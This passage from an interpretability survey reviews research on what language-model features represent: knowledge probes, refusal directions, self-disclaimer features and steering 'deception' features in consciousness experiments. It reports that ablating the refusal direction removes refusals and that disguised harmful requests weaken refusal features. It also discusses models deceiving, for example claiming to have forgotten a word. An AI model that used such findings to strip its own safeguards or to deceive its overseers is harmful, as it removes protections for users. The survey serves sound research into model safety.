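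But the models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so a probe that measured Llama's knowledge would also look like a good measure of Gemma's. The researchers therefore kept the same probes and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage over other models' activations for all three models on all three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, or about two or three extra correct rankings in every hundred pairs. It was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards.

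This is decent evidence that models have some private information about what they can recall, and that most of what predicts their success is public. Other studies find that the private part is small. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports that the model's own contribution shrinks substantially after controlling for cues in the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and found that a baseline using features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did (0.681 against 0.683). Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where difficulty can't differ.

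All of these results come from probes or from the models' answers. Ferrando and colleagues found entity features in three models but didn't test whether one model's features predict another model's recall. The test would be fairly easy to run, since Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B appear in both studies. A researcher would take entities that only Gemma knows and entities that only Llama knows, then check whether each model's "known" feature matches its own recall. An entity's fame would be the same for both models, so it could not explain a difference between them.

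### Training in new facts

An even more direct test is to teach a model new facts and see whether the feature changes, as in the example of the invented Mirela Dobrin. Ferrando and colleagues report no such experiment, and neither Anthropic's account of its circuit nor Vicentino's abstract mentions one.

Related experiments suggest that such contrast experiments are feasible. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers asked models to recall every diary entry of a given person, no more and no fewer. Large enough models stopped at the right number, while smaller ones often recalled a random number of entries. This is good behavioural evidence that the larger models have a sense of how much there is to recall, but the researchers did not look for a feature behind it.

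Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did examine models' internals, but they studied preferences rather than facts. They trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences that the training examples never stated. For instance, a model might learn how much one character cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. They then asked the model to rate those preferences numerically. Early in training, the 32B model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to report its preferences.

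To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair built on the early version and the other on the late version. They measured which of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. So a model can use what it has learned for some time before its statements about itself rely on the same components. The same comparison for entities could show whether the components that stop a model from answering a question about Dobrin also lead it to say that it has never heard of her.

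## Experiments on features labelled as refusal

Refusals are easier to check than knowledge, because anyone can read a reply and see whether the model declined. Features whose activation correlates with refusals are therefore fairly easy to find, but it is harder to work out what they track. If a user asks a chat model how to steal a car and it replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," a feature active in the exchange could track the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, the wording of the reply, or refusal as a topic. It could also record that the model is now refusing, which is what the label "refusal underway" literally means.

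In a typical refusal all five are present. They come apart in less typical cases:

| What the feature tracks | Model answers a harmful request | Model refuses a harmless request | Model reads a story in which somebody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the request | On | Off | Off |
| Decision to refuse | Off | On | Off |
| Wording of a refusal | Off | On | On |
| Refusal as a topic | Off | On once the reply declines | On |
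| Record of refusing | Off | On | Off |

The decision and the record match in all three cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from timing and ablation.

### One direction, then eleven

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

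$$r = \bar{h}(\text{harmful}) - \bar{h}(\text{harmless})$$

Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless instructions. Ablating it reduced refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models had refused before.

The direction is called the refusal direction because of these effects, but it is computed by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. As a toy example, suppose harm in the request moves the activation by (3, 0) and the decision to refuse moves it by (0, 4). If the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, then $r$ is (3, 4), a mixture of both. Adding $r$ could cause a refusal through either part. To isolate the decision, a researcher would need cases where harm and refusal don't coincide. For instance, subtracting the activations for accepted harmless requests from those for refused harmless ones gives (0, 4).

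*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) examines single SAE features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It shows a sample of features that were active while the model refused to write instructions for making a weapon. Only five of them affected whether the model refused. A labeller who saw only this refusal could have labelled any of the sampled features "refusal".

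Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained unsafe prompts, while others contained prompts that were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering with any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, but the style of the replies differed. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete prompts produced short expressions of confusion.

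Strong steering with any of the eleven directions also had a serious side effect, which was that Gemma 2 9B refused far more harmless prompts. On a test set where it normally refuses half of them, it refused between 93 and 100%, about the same share as for harmful prompts. At these strengths, the direction makes the model refuse almost regardless of whether the request is harmful.

Joad and colleagues then looked for SAE features behind the directions and found a small core shared by the different kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to a style or subject. Steering with random features had much weaker effects than steering with these. The labels are less convincing, because a language model helped to write them, and for several shared features it gave a label about harm when the examples came from one dataset and a label about the model's limitations when they came from another.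 The feature ranking also compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, leaving out harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. Some of the "refusal" core could therefore be tracking harm, and many of its labels mention harmful requests or prohibited content.

Harm can't be the whole explanation, though. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of four prompts and found that refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge have similar directions, with a peak cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model. A question about something that doesn't exist isn't dangerous, so the shared part probably isn't about danger. In the last layer, the shared part promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure".

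### Harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish features for harm from features for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for features that affect refusals of seven kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and violence. They interpreted the features that came up for every kind, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features, and those that came up for only some kinds as harm features.

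Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large weakened them by 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that the harm features come before the refusal features and help to activate them. But the sorting rule would also count a feature for harm in general as refusal, because such a feature would come up for all seven kinds of request.

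A comparison with jailbreaks is more informative because it helps separate refusal from harm. When disguising a harmful request got Llama to comply, the refusal features were 40% weaker than for the plainly worded request, and the harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker. This separation is less clean, perhaps because the disguise also hid some of the words that harm features respond to.

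Yeo and colleagues also measured side effects on general ability. With their chosen features suppressed, Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 62.2% to 60.1%, while Llama's rose slightly. Llama lost about four points on a set of science questions. When they instead chose features by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, Gemma's mathematics score fell to 23.2%. This method selected many features with no evident link to refusal. A model that has lost most of its arithmetic ability may also stop refusing, so its compliance is weak evidence about what the features represent. At high strengths, Llama sometimes repeated the word "the", which a simple search for refusal phrases would count as compliance.

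*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harmfulness from refusal most clearly. The study used harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and read the activations at two places. At the last token of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn, they were closer to those for other accepted instructions. Activations for refused harmless instructions also shifted, from the harmless group to the refused group.

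So the activations seem to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, what the model will do. The two directions are nearly at right angles. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harm signal almost unchanged, as we would expect if that signal depends on the request rather than on the model's policy.

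### Declining and saying "sorry"

To test what the directions mean, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Steering with the harm direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction left it at "No". In another example from their slides, about making a bomb, steering with the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the refusal direction represented danger, steering with it should have pushed the model towards "Certainly".

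But "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. A reader made this point in a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post. The researchers agreed that the name "refusal direction" is "mainly a functional description" and that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words. They added that it would be interesting to know whether models have a concept of declining at all.

Refusals begin so predictably that their first word is a serious confounder. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at 0.26. A feature that is active just before Llama refuses may represent only that the next word is "I".

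In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions about recent events. The model sometimes declines these for lack of knowledge, with the words "As of my knowledge cutoff". One SAE feature was active on every refusal. When Kazei steered with it on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a refusal opening became the most likely start in all 30, but only about a third of the full replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without steering, had about the same result. The feature's direction therefore seems to select an opening, which the model then continues as it would any other text.

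Another feature in Qwen, labelled as apologies, was active on 97% of the refusals. The refusals contained no apologies, and steering with the feature did not produce any. Kazei interprets the feature as marking a polite, deferential register. It could also be a pure monitor of refusals, which would be active during them without causing them, but Kazei's explanation is simpler.

Replies can also refuse without stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, includes replies that explain at length before the first overt sign of declining. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines replies that judges had labelled as refusals, and its categories allow for some that open with sympathy or begin by complying. A feature for the act of refusing should be active on all these replies, so they would be a useful test.

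### When the feature is active

If a feature is active on the dangerous words in a request, that supports the interpretation that it represents harm. The feature is unlikely to be a record of refusing, because the model may not have processed the whole request yet. For example, a request that begins "How can I kill" could turn out to be about a computer process.

A feature that is active just before the first word of the reply could represent a decision to refuse or a plan for the wording. The refusal features that Yeo and colleagues found are most active here, on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that an ordinary chat model has to make any decision to refuse by this point, whereas a reasoning model can make it anywhere in its chain of thought. In a reasoning model, the feature might be responding to a sentence already in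 the text, such as "I should decline this". The feature could also represent the harmfulness of the request, because attention can carry information about the request forward to the last token.

A feature that becomes active only after "I'm sorry, I can't" cannot have caused the refusal to start. It could be a record of refusing or a response to the words themselves. A separate record may be unnecessary, because the model can attend to its earlier output on every forward pass.

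Refusing takes more than one forward pass. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that adding a harm direction in an early layer on a single pass made refusal words more likely for only about two layers before the effect died out. The model did refuse when the direction was added on every pass. Something has to sustain a refusal as the model writes, but it could be the harm signal together with the growing text. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also found that the refusal signal can be strong while the model is complying with a harmful request, which counts against calling the signal a record of refusing.

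### Refusals by other speakers

A feature that tracks the model's own refusal should stay inactive when a user writes "I told my landlord I can't pay more" or when a character in a novel turns down a proposal. There doesn't seem to be a published test of refusal features on such texts, although one would take little work. A researcher could ask the model to translate or continue each passage, so that the model processes someone else's refusal while complying with the request.

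The closest evidence comes from the automated labels that Yeo and colleagues list for some of their refusal features in Llama. These labels mention advertising and promotional content, or safety and suitability in using products. The excerpts that activate the features most strongly are ordinary web text, such as advice to "proceed with extreme caution" and a sentence about somebody who is allowed only one visit. The features seem to respond to warnings and restrictions by any writer, though they may still play a special part in the model's own refusals.

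Joad and colleagues cite work showing that base models, which have had no chat training, already refuse fairly often, and that refusal directions carry over between base and chat models. This also supports the idea that the refusal direction began as a way to predict text in which someone declines.

The refusal direction also shows little sign of marking who is refusing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared it with a direction that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. The two were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. A model could still combine separate signals for refusal and for the assistant, so this doesn't rule out a record of who is refusing.

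### From a cause to a record

If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the direction causes refusal, at least at that strength, but it may not represent a refusal as happening. For example, adding the harm direction that Zhao and colleagues found also makes models refuse harmless requests, even though its effect on the harm question suggests that it represents danger.

One reply is that a control signal can also carry information about the act it controls, as intentions do on Millikan's account. Kazei provides evidence that such information is present. A probe on the activations before the first word of the response predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly better than the wording of the question did, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was too small to count as evidence.

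The feature does carry information that a refusal is coming, but so does a danger signal that causes refusals. The label "refusal underway" is true only if some other part of the model also uses the feature as information that a refusal is coming.

Son and colleagues describe a possible case of such a use. In their account, the model first commits to refusing, and later layers then supply the grounds, such as missing information or a legal problem. A component that supplies these grounds might well depend on a signal that a refusal is coming. It might also respond directly to the request without using the commitment, and their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

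A researcher could test this by adapting the question that Zhao and colleagues added. Before the model replies to a harmless request, the researcher would ask it, "Are you about to decline this? Answer yes or no", while steering gently with the refusal direction. If the direction only promotes refusal words, the answer should move towards "no". If the model uses the direction as information about what it is going to do, the answer should move towards "yes".

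## Steering experiments on self, disclaimer and deception features

Labels such as "self", "AI self-disclaimer" and "deception" are harder to check than "refusal", because steering with these features changes how the model describes itself, and often nobody knows what an accurate description would be. Researchers have still drawn bold conclusions from such experiments, including that a model's denials of consciousness may be roleplay.

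### Features active on questions about the model

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and asked the model questions about itself. They listed the features that were most active across these questions, leaving out any that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The list included features for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits.

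The researchers cautioned that a feature for emotions might be active because Claude is telling the user that it has no emotions, and one for harmful AI because Claude is explaining that its training made it harmless. They suggested that Claude's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI. This claim is about the character and leaves open what the network represents about itself.

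The SAEs' training data also supports a modest reading. It contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, so the SAEs must have learned these features from other text. The feature that seemed most important to the assistant character was active in ordinary text containing dialogue, including lines spoken by a secretary and a host. When the researchers set it to minus twice its maximum, Claude dropped the assistant character and answered more like a human. The feature evidently helps produce the character, but it may represent something like "the helpful party in a dialogue".

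### One label on several features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated the basic Claude experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One, labelled as mentions of coffee, activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

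Three other features, at layers 6, 19 and 29, all had the label "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects. The one at layer 29 responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering against a "self" feature of this kind might remove "myself" from the output without changing anything the model represents about itself.

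The strength of steering also mattered. Llama normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature at strength 1, it wrote about soccer and basketball and never mentioned tennis. At strength 2, it wrote about tennis. A researcher who tried only strength 1 would have had little reason to accept the feature's label, even though it was correct.

### Assistant features in role-played characters

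In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish the speakers a model can produce. They had Gemma 3 4B reply as its default assistant or as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or write a story with characters of its own. They read features on the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and on the words "you" and "I".

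After several filters, 529 features remained across three layers. The researchers steered with each one in both directions at twice its peak strength, and a language model described the effects from 72 steered outputs and 36 normal ones. The researchers then labelled the features by hand, so the labels are based on the effects of steering rather than on top-activating examples.

Fifteen features made the output more like the default assistant, and some of them stayed active when Gemma was playing another character. One of these, at layer 22, makes the output mention Gemma's identity as a language model made by Google. It was active in 11 to 68% of role-play samples, depending on the character, but in at most about 2% of stories. Chat format alone can't explain this difference, because the story requests used the same format. But the prompts differed between the three settings, so the feature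 could be responding to a kind of prompt, such as one in which a user confides in somebody.

Another feature, at layer 9, comes closer to what the label "self" implies. According to *The Assistant in Disguise*, a summary of the study, it combines being an AI with the question of whom the conversation is about. When the researchers steered against it, Gemma behaved as if the user were talking about somebody else. Perry's shopper similarly failed to recognise himself in a description that fitted him. But steering this strong might just confuse the model about pronouns, so it would help to know whether Gemma makes the same mistake about other people in the conversation.

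Two of the study's other results show that a feature can make the assistant appear without representing it. Four features at layer 9 made the assistant interrupt a character or a story to comment on the task, but these features were mostly active outside ordinary assistant conversations. One of the four was active only when Gemma was starting a story.

The assistant's manner also returned when the researchers steered *against* certain features for vivid, literary writing. One of these, feature 133, was active in every story but in only 4% of ordinary assistant conversations. The researchers found no feature for the assistant's usual way of speaking, and they attribute that style to the absence of the literary features. Someone who saw only the effect of suppressing feature 133 might have labelled it "concealing the assistant", although what it does is make prose more vivid.

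### The steering grid

Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell in a grid. The columns are different negative and positive strengths, and the rows are steering with one feature, with several features together, or with a random direction that changes the residual stream by the same amount.

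To match the amounts, a researcher needs the combined length of the features' directions. For three directions of length 1, with cosine similarities $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$, it is

$$\lVert d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2(c_{12} + c_{13} + c_{23})}.$$

The three features in the study's main set had pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the sum of their unit vectors has a length of 1.91. Steering with all three at strength 500 therefore moves the residual stream by about 955. A fair comparison would steer with a single feature or a random direction at a strength of about 1,000.

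The researchers labelled one of the three features, from Qwen3-1.7B, "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activate it most strongly often open with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about its nature, including whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength.

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
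|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Lexically intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature to strength +500 reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, and Qwen began to describe itself as deep in contemplation, pondering the nature of thought. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it should have kept them at least as common.

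Much of this text was damaged. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were lexically intact, meaning that they repeated no five-word sequence and had a reasonably varied vocabulary. Most of the others repeated phrases. The usual automatic check, which looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of them. Researchers who rely on this check in a steering study could easily mistake damage for a change of voice.

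Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the feature has two modes, disclaiming and contemplating, and that the label describes only the first. But the label may have been wrong from the start. When they gave four of the feature's strongest examples to two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both described the feature as introspective reflection on personal thoughts. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although half the examples began with one. If the feature represents introspection, amplifying it should produce a contemplative voice, and the disclaimers may be what Qwen normally writes when introspection comes up.

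### From "I" to "we"

The result was cleaner for a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled as disclaimers and comparisons with humans. The researchers steered against it at strength 200 and collected 36 answers to three open-ended questions. The share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly nine in ten answers were lexically intact, and their vocabulary was about as varied as before.

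Disclaimers fell only from 97.2% to 61.1%, although the study presents the "we" voice as replacing them. All 36 answers used the "we" voice, so 22 must have contained both. In one sample answer, Gemma still presents itself as an AI, referring to "our ability to generate human-like text". The feature may have more to do with speaking as a single "I" than with disclaiming. That would also explain why amplifying it to +200 left disclaimers at 97.2%, though they were already too common to rise much.

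It is unknown how many features switch like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first tested three Qwen features, and the disclaimer feature was the only positive case. Steering with the second, labelled as humans creating art, made philosophical vocabulary steadily more common as the strength increased, except for a small drop at the highest strength. The third, labelled as metaphysical questions, appeared to switch at the highest strength, but 88.9% of the outputs at that strength were degenerate, mostly word loops and strings of nonsense.

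The researchers then screened 50 Qwen features, using 12,000 outputs. They found one candidate, but its outputs turned out to be isolated words separated by commas. At the steering strengths needed to change Qwen's style, its text was already repetitive, so the screen had little chance of finding a clean case. For this reason, the researchers don't take the result as evidence that switches are rare.

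### Matched random controls

The joint experiment shows why a control should match the size of an intervention. The three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Qwen could still write a tomato soup recipe when the researchers suppressed any one of them at a strength of 500. When they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the recipe layout but filled it with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" after the difficulty level.

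These codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions of matched size. Five other size-matched sets of three features produced none in 360 outputs. The codes are therefore specific to this set of directions, at least among those tested, but the three labels give no reason to expect problems with soup.

Random directions of the matched size also degraded Qwen's output, reducing the variety of its vocabulary by about a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't report how often random directions also remove disclaimers, the comparison that would matter most for the "AI self-disclaimer" label.

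*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) gives another reason to require such controls. It cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that their random baselines also edited a model's behaviour about as well as trained SAEs did.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, drew the most striking conclusion from steering self-referential features. They first gave seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models a prompt telling them to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66 to 100% of trials. With other prompts, six of the seven almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus often did.

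To test whether such reports were roleplay, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model for which the company Goodfire had trained an SAE. They gave it the same prompt, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. During the run, they suppressed or amplified features with labels about deception or roleplay. Berg and colleagues give the results for six individual features on a web page about the study, with ten runs at each steering strength.

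| Goodfire's label | Says yes at −0.6 | Unsteered | Says yes at +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
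| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |

In the main test, they steered with two to four such features at a time. Llama affirmed that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 with the features amplified. Berg and colleagues state plainly that this isn't evidence enough to call any model conscious. But they also write that, at face value, the result implies that models may be roleplaying their *denials* of experience. The argument has four steps:

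1. Suppressing these features makes Llama say that it is conscious, and amplifying them makes it deny this.
2. The features represent deception and roleplay by the model.
3. Llama is therefore more honest when the features are suppressed.
4. So its affirmations are its more honest answers, and its denials may be the performance.

The first step is well supported for this model and this prompt, because the difference is large and the effects of the six features are mostly in the same direction. The other three steps depend on what the features represent.

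### Whether the labels are right

The second step assumes that Goodfire's labels are accurate and adds a further assumption the argument needs, that the features represent Llama's own deception. Most of the labels describe deception as a topic. The label "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", for example, would fit a feature that activates on spy novels. Only two of the six labels clearly concern an AI playing a role.

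If the features represent pretence as a subject, the results make sense without any dishonesty on Llama's part. Amplifying them while the model discusses its consciousness should lead it to write that the consciousness is a pretence, which is also a denial of awareness. In some of the sample answers with the features amplified, Llama called itself a machine designed to maintain an illusion of awareness and described its words as a fabrication. Suppressing the features would make a plain "Yes. I am." more likely.

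At −0.6, the two features with labels about roleplay by the assistant and concealing an artificial nature produced 20 affirmations in 20 runs. The two with labels about deception in general produced 13 in 20. The result may have more to do with the subject of artificial minds than with dishonesty, but the numbers are small and I chose this comparison after seeing the data.

"Suppression" is also a slightly misleading name for this intervention, because steering changes the model's activations even when a feature is off. A negative strength then pushes them away from anything the feature normally represents. If the six features are off when Llama denies being conscious, suppressing them doesn't remove any deception from the denial.

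A researcher could settle this by measuring how active the features are during unsteered denials, but Berg and colleagues report no such measurements. The closest evidence comes from Danilov and colleagues, who repeated their persona experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their clearest feature for immersive roleplay in that model was active in nearly every role-played reply and effectively never in default assistant replies. This is weak evidence against the idea that the default assistant's answers are roleplay, although it comes from a smaller model and a different feature.

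### Honesty and accuracy

Berg and colleagues have independent evidence for the third step. They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and truthfulness was higher under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. This gives the labels some support, since amplifying a deception feature should produce falsehoods.

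However, the paper gives no score for the unsteered model, so the gap might mean that suppression made Llama more truthful, that amplification made it less truthful, or that both made it less truthful by different amounts. The argument depends on the first explanation. A model may also repeat a popular myth because it is mistaken, so a lower score can reflect damaged recall as well as deception.

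Even if suppression makes Llama honest, the fourth step doesn't follow. An honest answer can still be wrong if the speaker doesn't know the truth, and nobody has shown that Llama can tell whether it is conscious. Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that Llama is imitating human self-descriptions from its training data without representing this as roleplay, in which case its claims to be conscious needn't involve deception features.

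The 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet included a better-controlled test of honesty. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its context. Claude normally claimed to have forgotten it, but answered accurately when they amplified a feature for openness and honesty. The researchers knew the correct answer, so they could count the steered output as more honest, but they have no such check when a model is asked whether it is conscious.

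### Controls and replies

Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after three other prompts: one about Roman history, one asking for ideas about consciousness, and one with no preparation. Llama never reported an experience in 20 trials per condition, whether they suppressed or amplified the features, so suppression alone doesn't produce the claims.

This control complicates the conclusion about roleplay. If suppression makes Llama honest, then its denials after the other three prompts were honest. Berg and colleagues could reply that the experience exists only while the model is following the self-referential prompt. But that reply is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the near-identical disclaimers in the control conditions fit the idea that denials are roleplay.

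They also reply to two objections. One is that the models are merely playing along with the user. They argue that amplifying roleplay features should then have produced more claims of consciousness, but it produced fewer. This is a good reply if the labels are right. If amplification instead introduces the idea of pretence, the reply fails, because a model that is playing along would then have a reason to describe its awareness as fake.

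The other objection is that chat models learn during fine-tuning to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features might simply weaken this training. Berg and colleagues answer that suppression should then also bring out other content that fine-tuning discourages. They tested violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts and rated the replies from 1 to 5. With the features suppressed, no average rating was above 1.35. This is fair evidence that suppression doesn't weaken fine-tuning in general, but it can't rule out that suppression weakens only the training on what the model may claim about AI. Amplifying the features, by contrast, raised the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05.

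Finally, they point out that models from different companies described the self-referential state in similar words, such as "focused", "present" and "disciplined". But the models may have taken these words from the prompt, which told them to focus on the present state and remain disciplined.

The October 2025 version of the paper reports no control with random or unrelated features, which is a serious omission. Steering with several features makes the intervention larger: if their directions are at right angles, two features at the same strength change the activation 1.4 times as much as one, and four change it twice as much. A matched control would steer with random sets of two to four features and produce a change of the same total size. If these sets also moved the share of affirmations far from 30%, the labels would explain little of the effect.

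Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. A critique on Habr, a technology blogging site, raises the possibility that the researchers had switched off something other than deception. The published data don't resolve this reasonable concern.

### What steering can establish

Steering with a matched control and a good check for damaged text can show that later layers respond to a direction in a specific way, but not that the unsteered model was using the feature. Researchers who want to use steering to learn what a feature represents need questions on which the rival interpretations predict different answers.

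The consciousness question is poor at distinguishing between interpretations because so many of them predict "yes". Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* suggests another that does. It reports that steering some models away from the assistant character leads them to produce invented human backstories, and that at high strengths their output sometimes becomes theatrical and mystical. Llama's affirmations might be a mild case of this. Three duller questions, whose true answers are no, yes and yes, would separate the possibilities better.

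| What suppressing the features might do | "Are you human?" | "Are you a language model?" | "Is the swindler in this story lying?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's own deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the idea of deception | No | Yes | Often no |
| Make "yes" more likely | Often yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaken the assistant character | Often yes | Often no | Yes |

The swindler example matters most for judging whether a "deception" feature concerns the model itself. If suppressing the feature makes Llama miss other people's lies, the feature probably represents deception in general. If Llama still recognises those lies but stops lying itself, the feature is specifically connected to the model's own behaviour.

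A further test could extend the forgotten-word test. Researchers would give the model a word to hide in half the conversations and no word in the rest, then ask for the word in all of them while suppressing the feature. An honest model should reveal the word if it was given one and otherwise say there was none. A model that has only become more compliant might invent a word when it was given none.

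A feature that passed all these tests could still only cause deception, without tracking whether the model is being deceptive. A researcher could test for tracking by having the model answer a question honestly, then slightly amplifying the feature and asking the model whether its answer was deceptive. As a control, the researcher could ask the same question about someone else's honest answer. If amplification made the model call only its own answer deceptive, the model would be using the feature as information about its own behavior. Concept injection experiments use a similar design.

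## Experiments that change internal state while the text stays fixed

When a researcher keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's activations directly, any later feature that changes is responding to something other than the words. These experiments therefore test the self-directed reading more directly than comparisons between texts do. They also have an advantage over asking Llama whether it is conscious, because the researcher made the change and so knows the correct answer to a question about it.

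### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

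$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \bar{h}(\text{other words})$$

On injection trials, he added a multiple of this vector at one layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before using the word, and then identified the thought. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

Lindsey set four criteria for calling such a report introspective.

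| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claiming to know a fact the model doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | "I'm a transformer", learned in training |
| Internality | The state affects the report without going through the model's own output | Noticing a jailbreak by rereading one's odd replies |
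| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own state before reporting it | Saying "love" only because the injection promotes that word |

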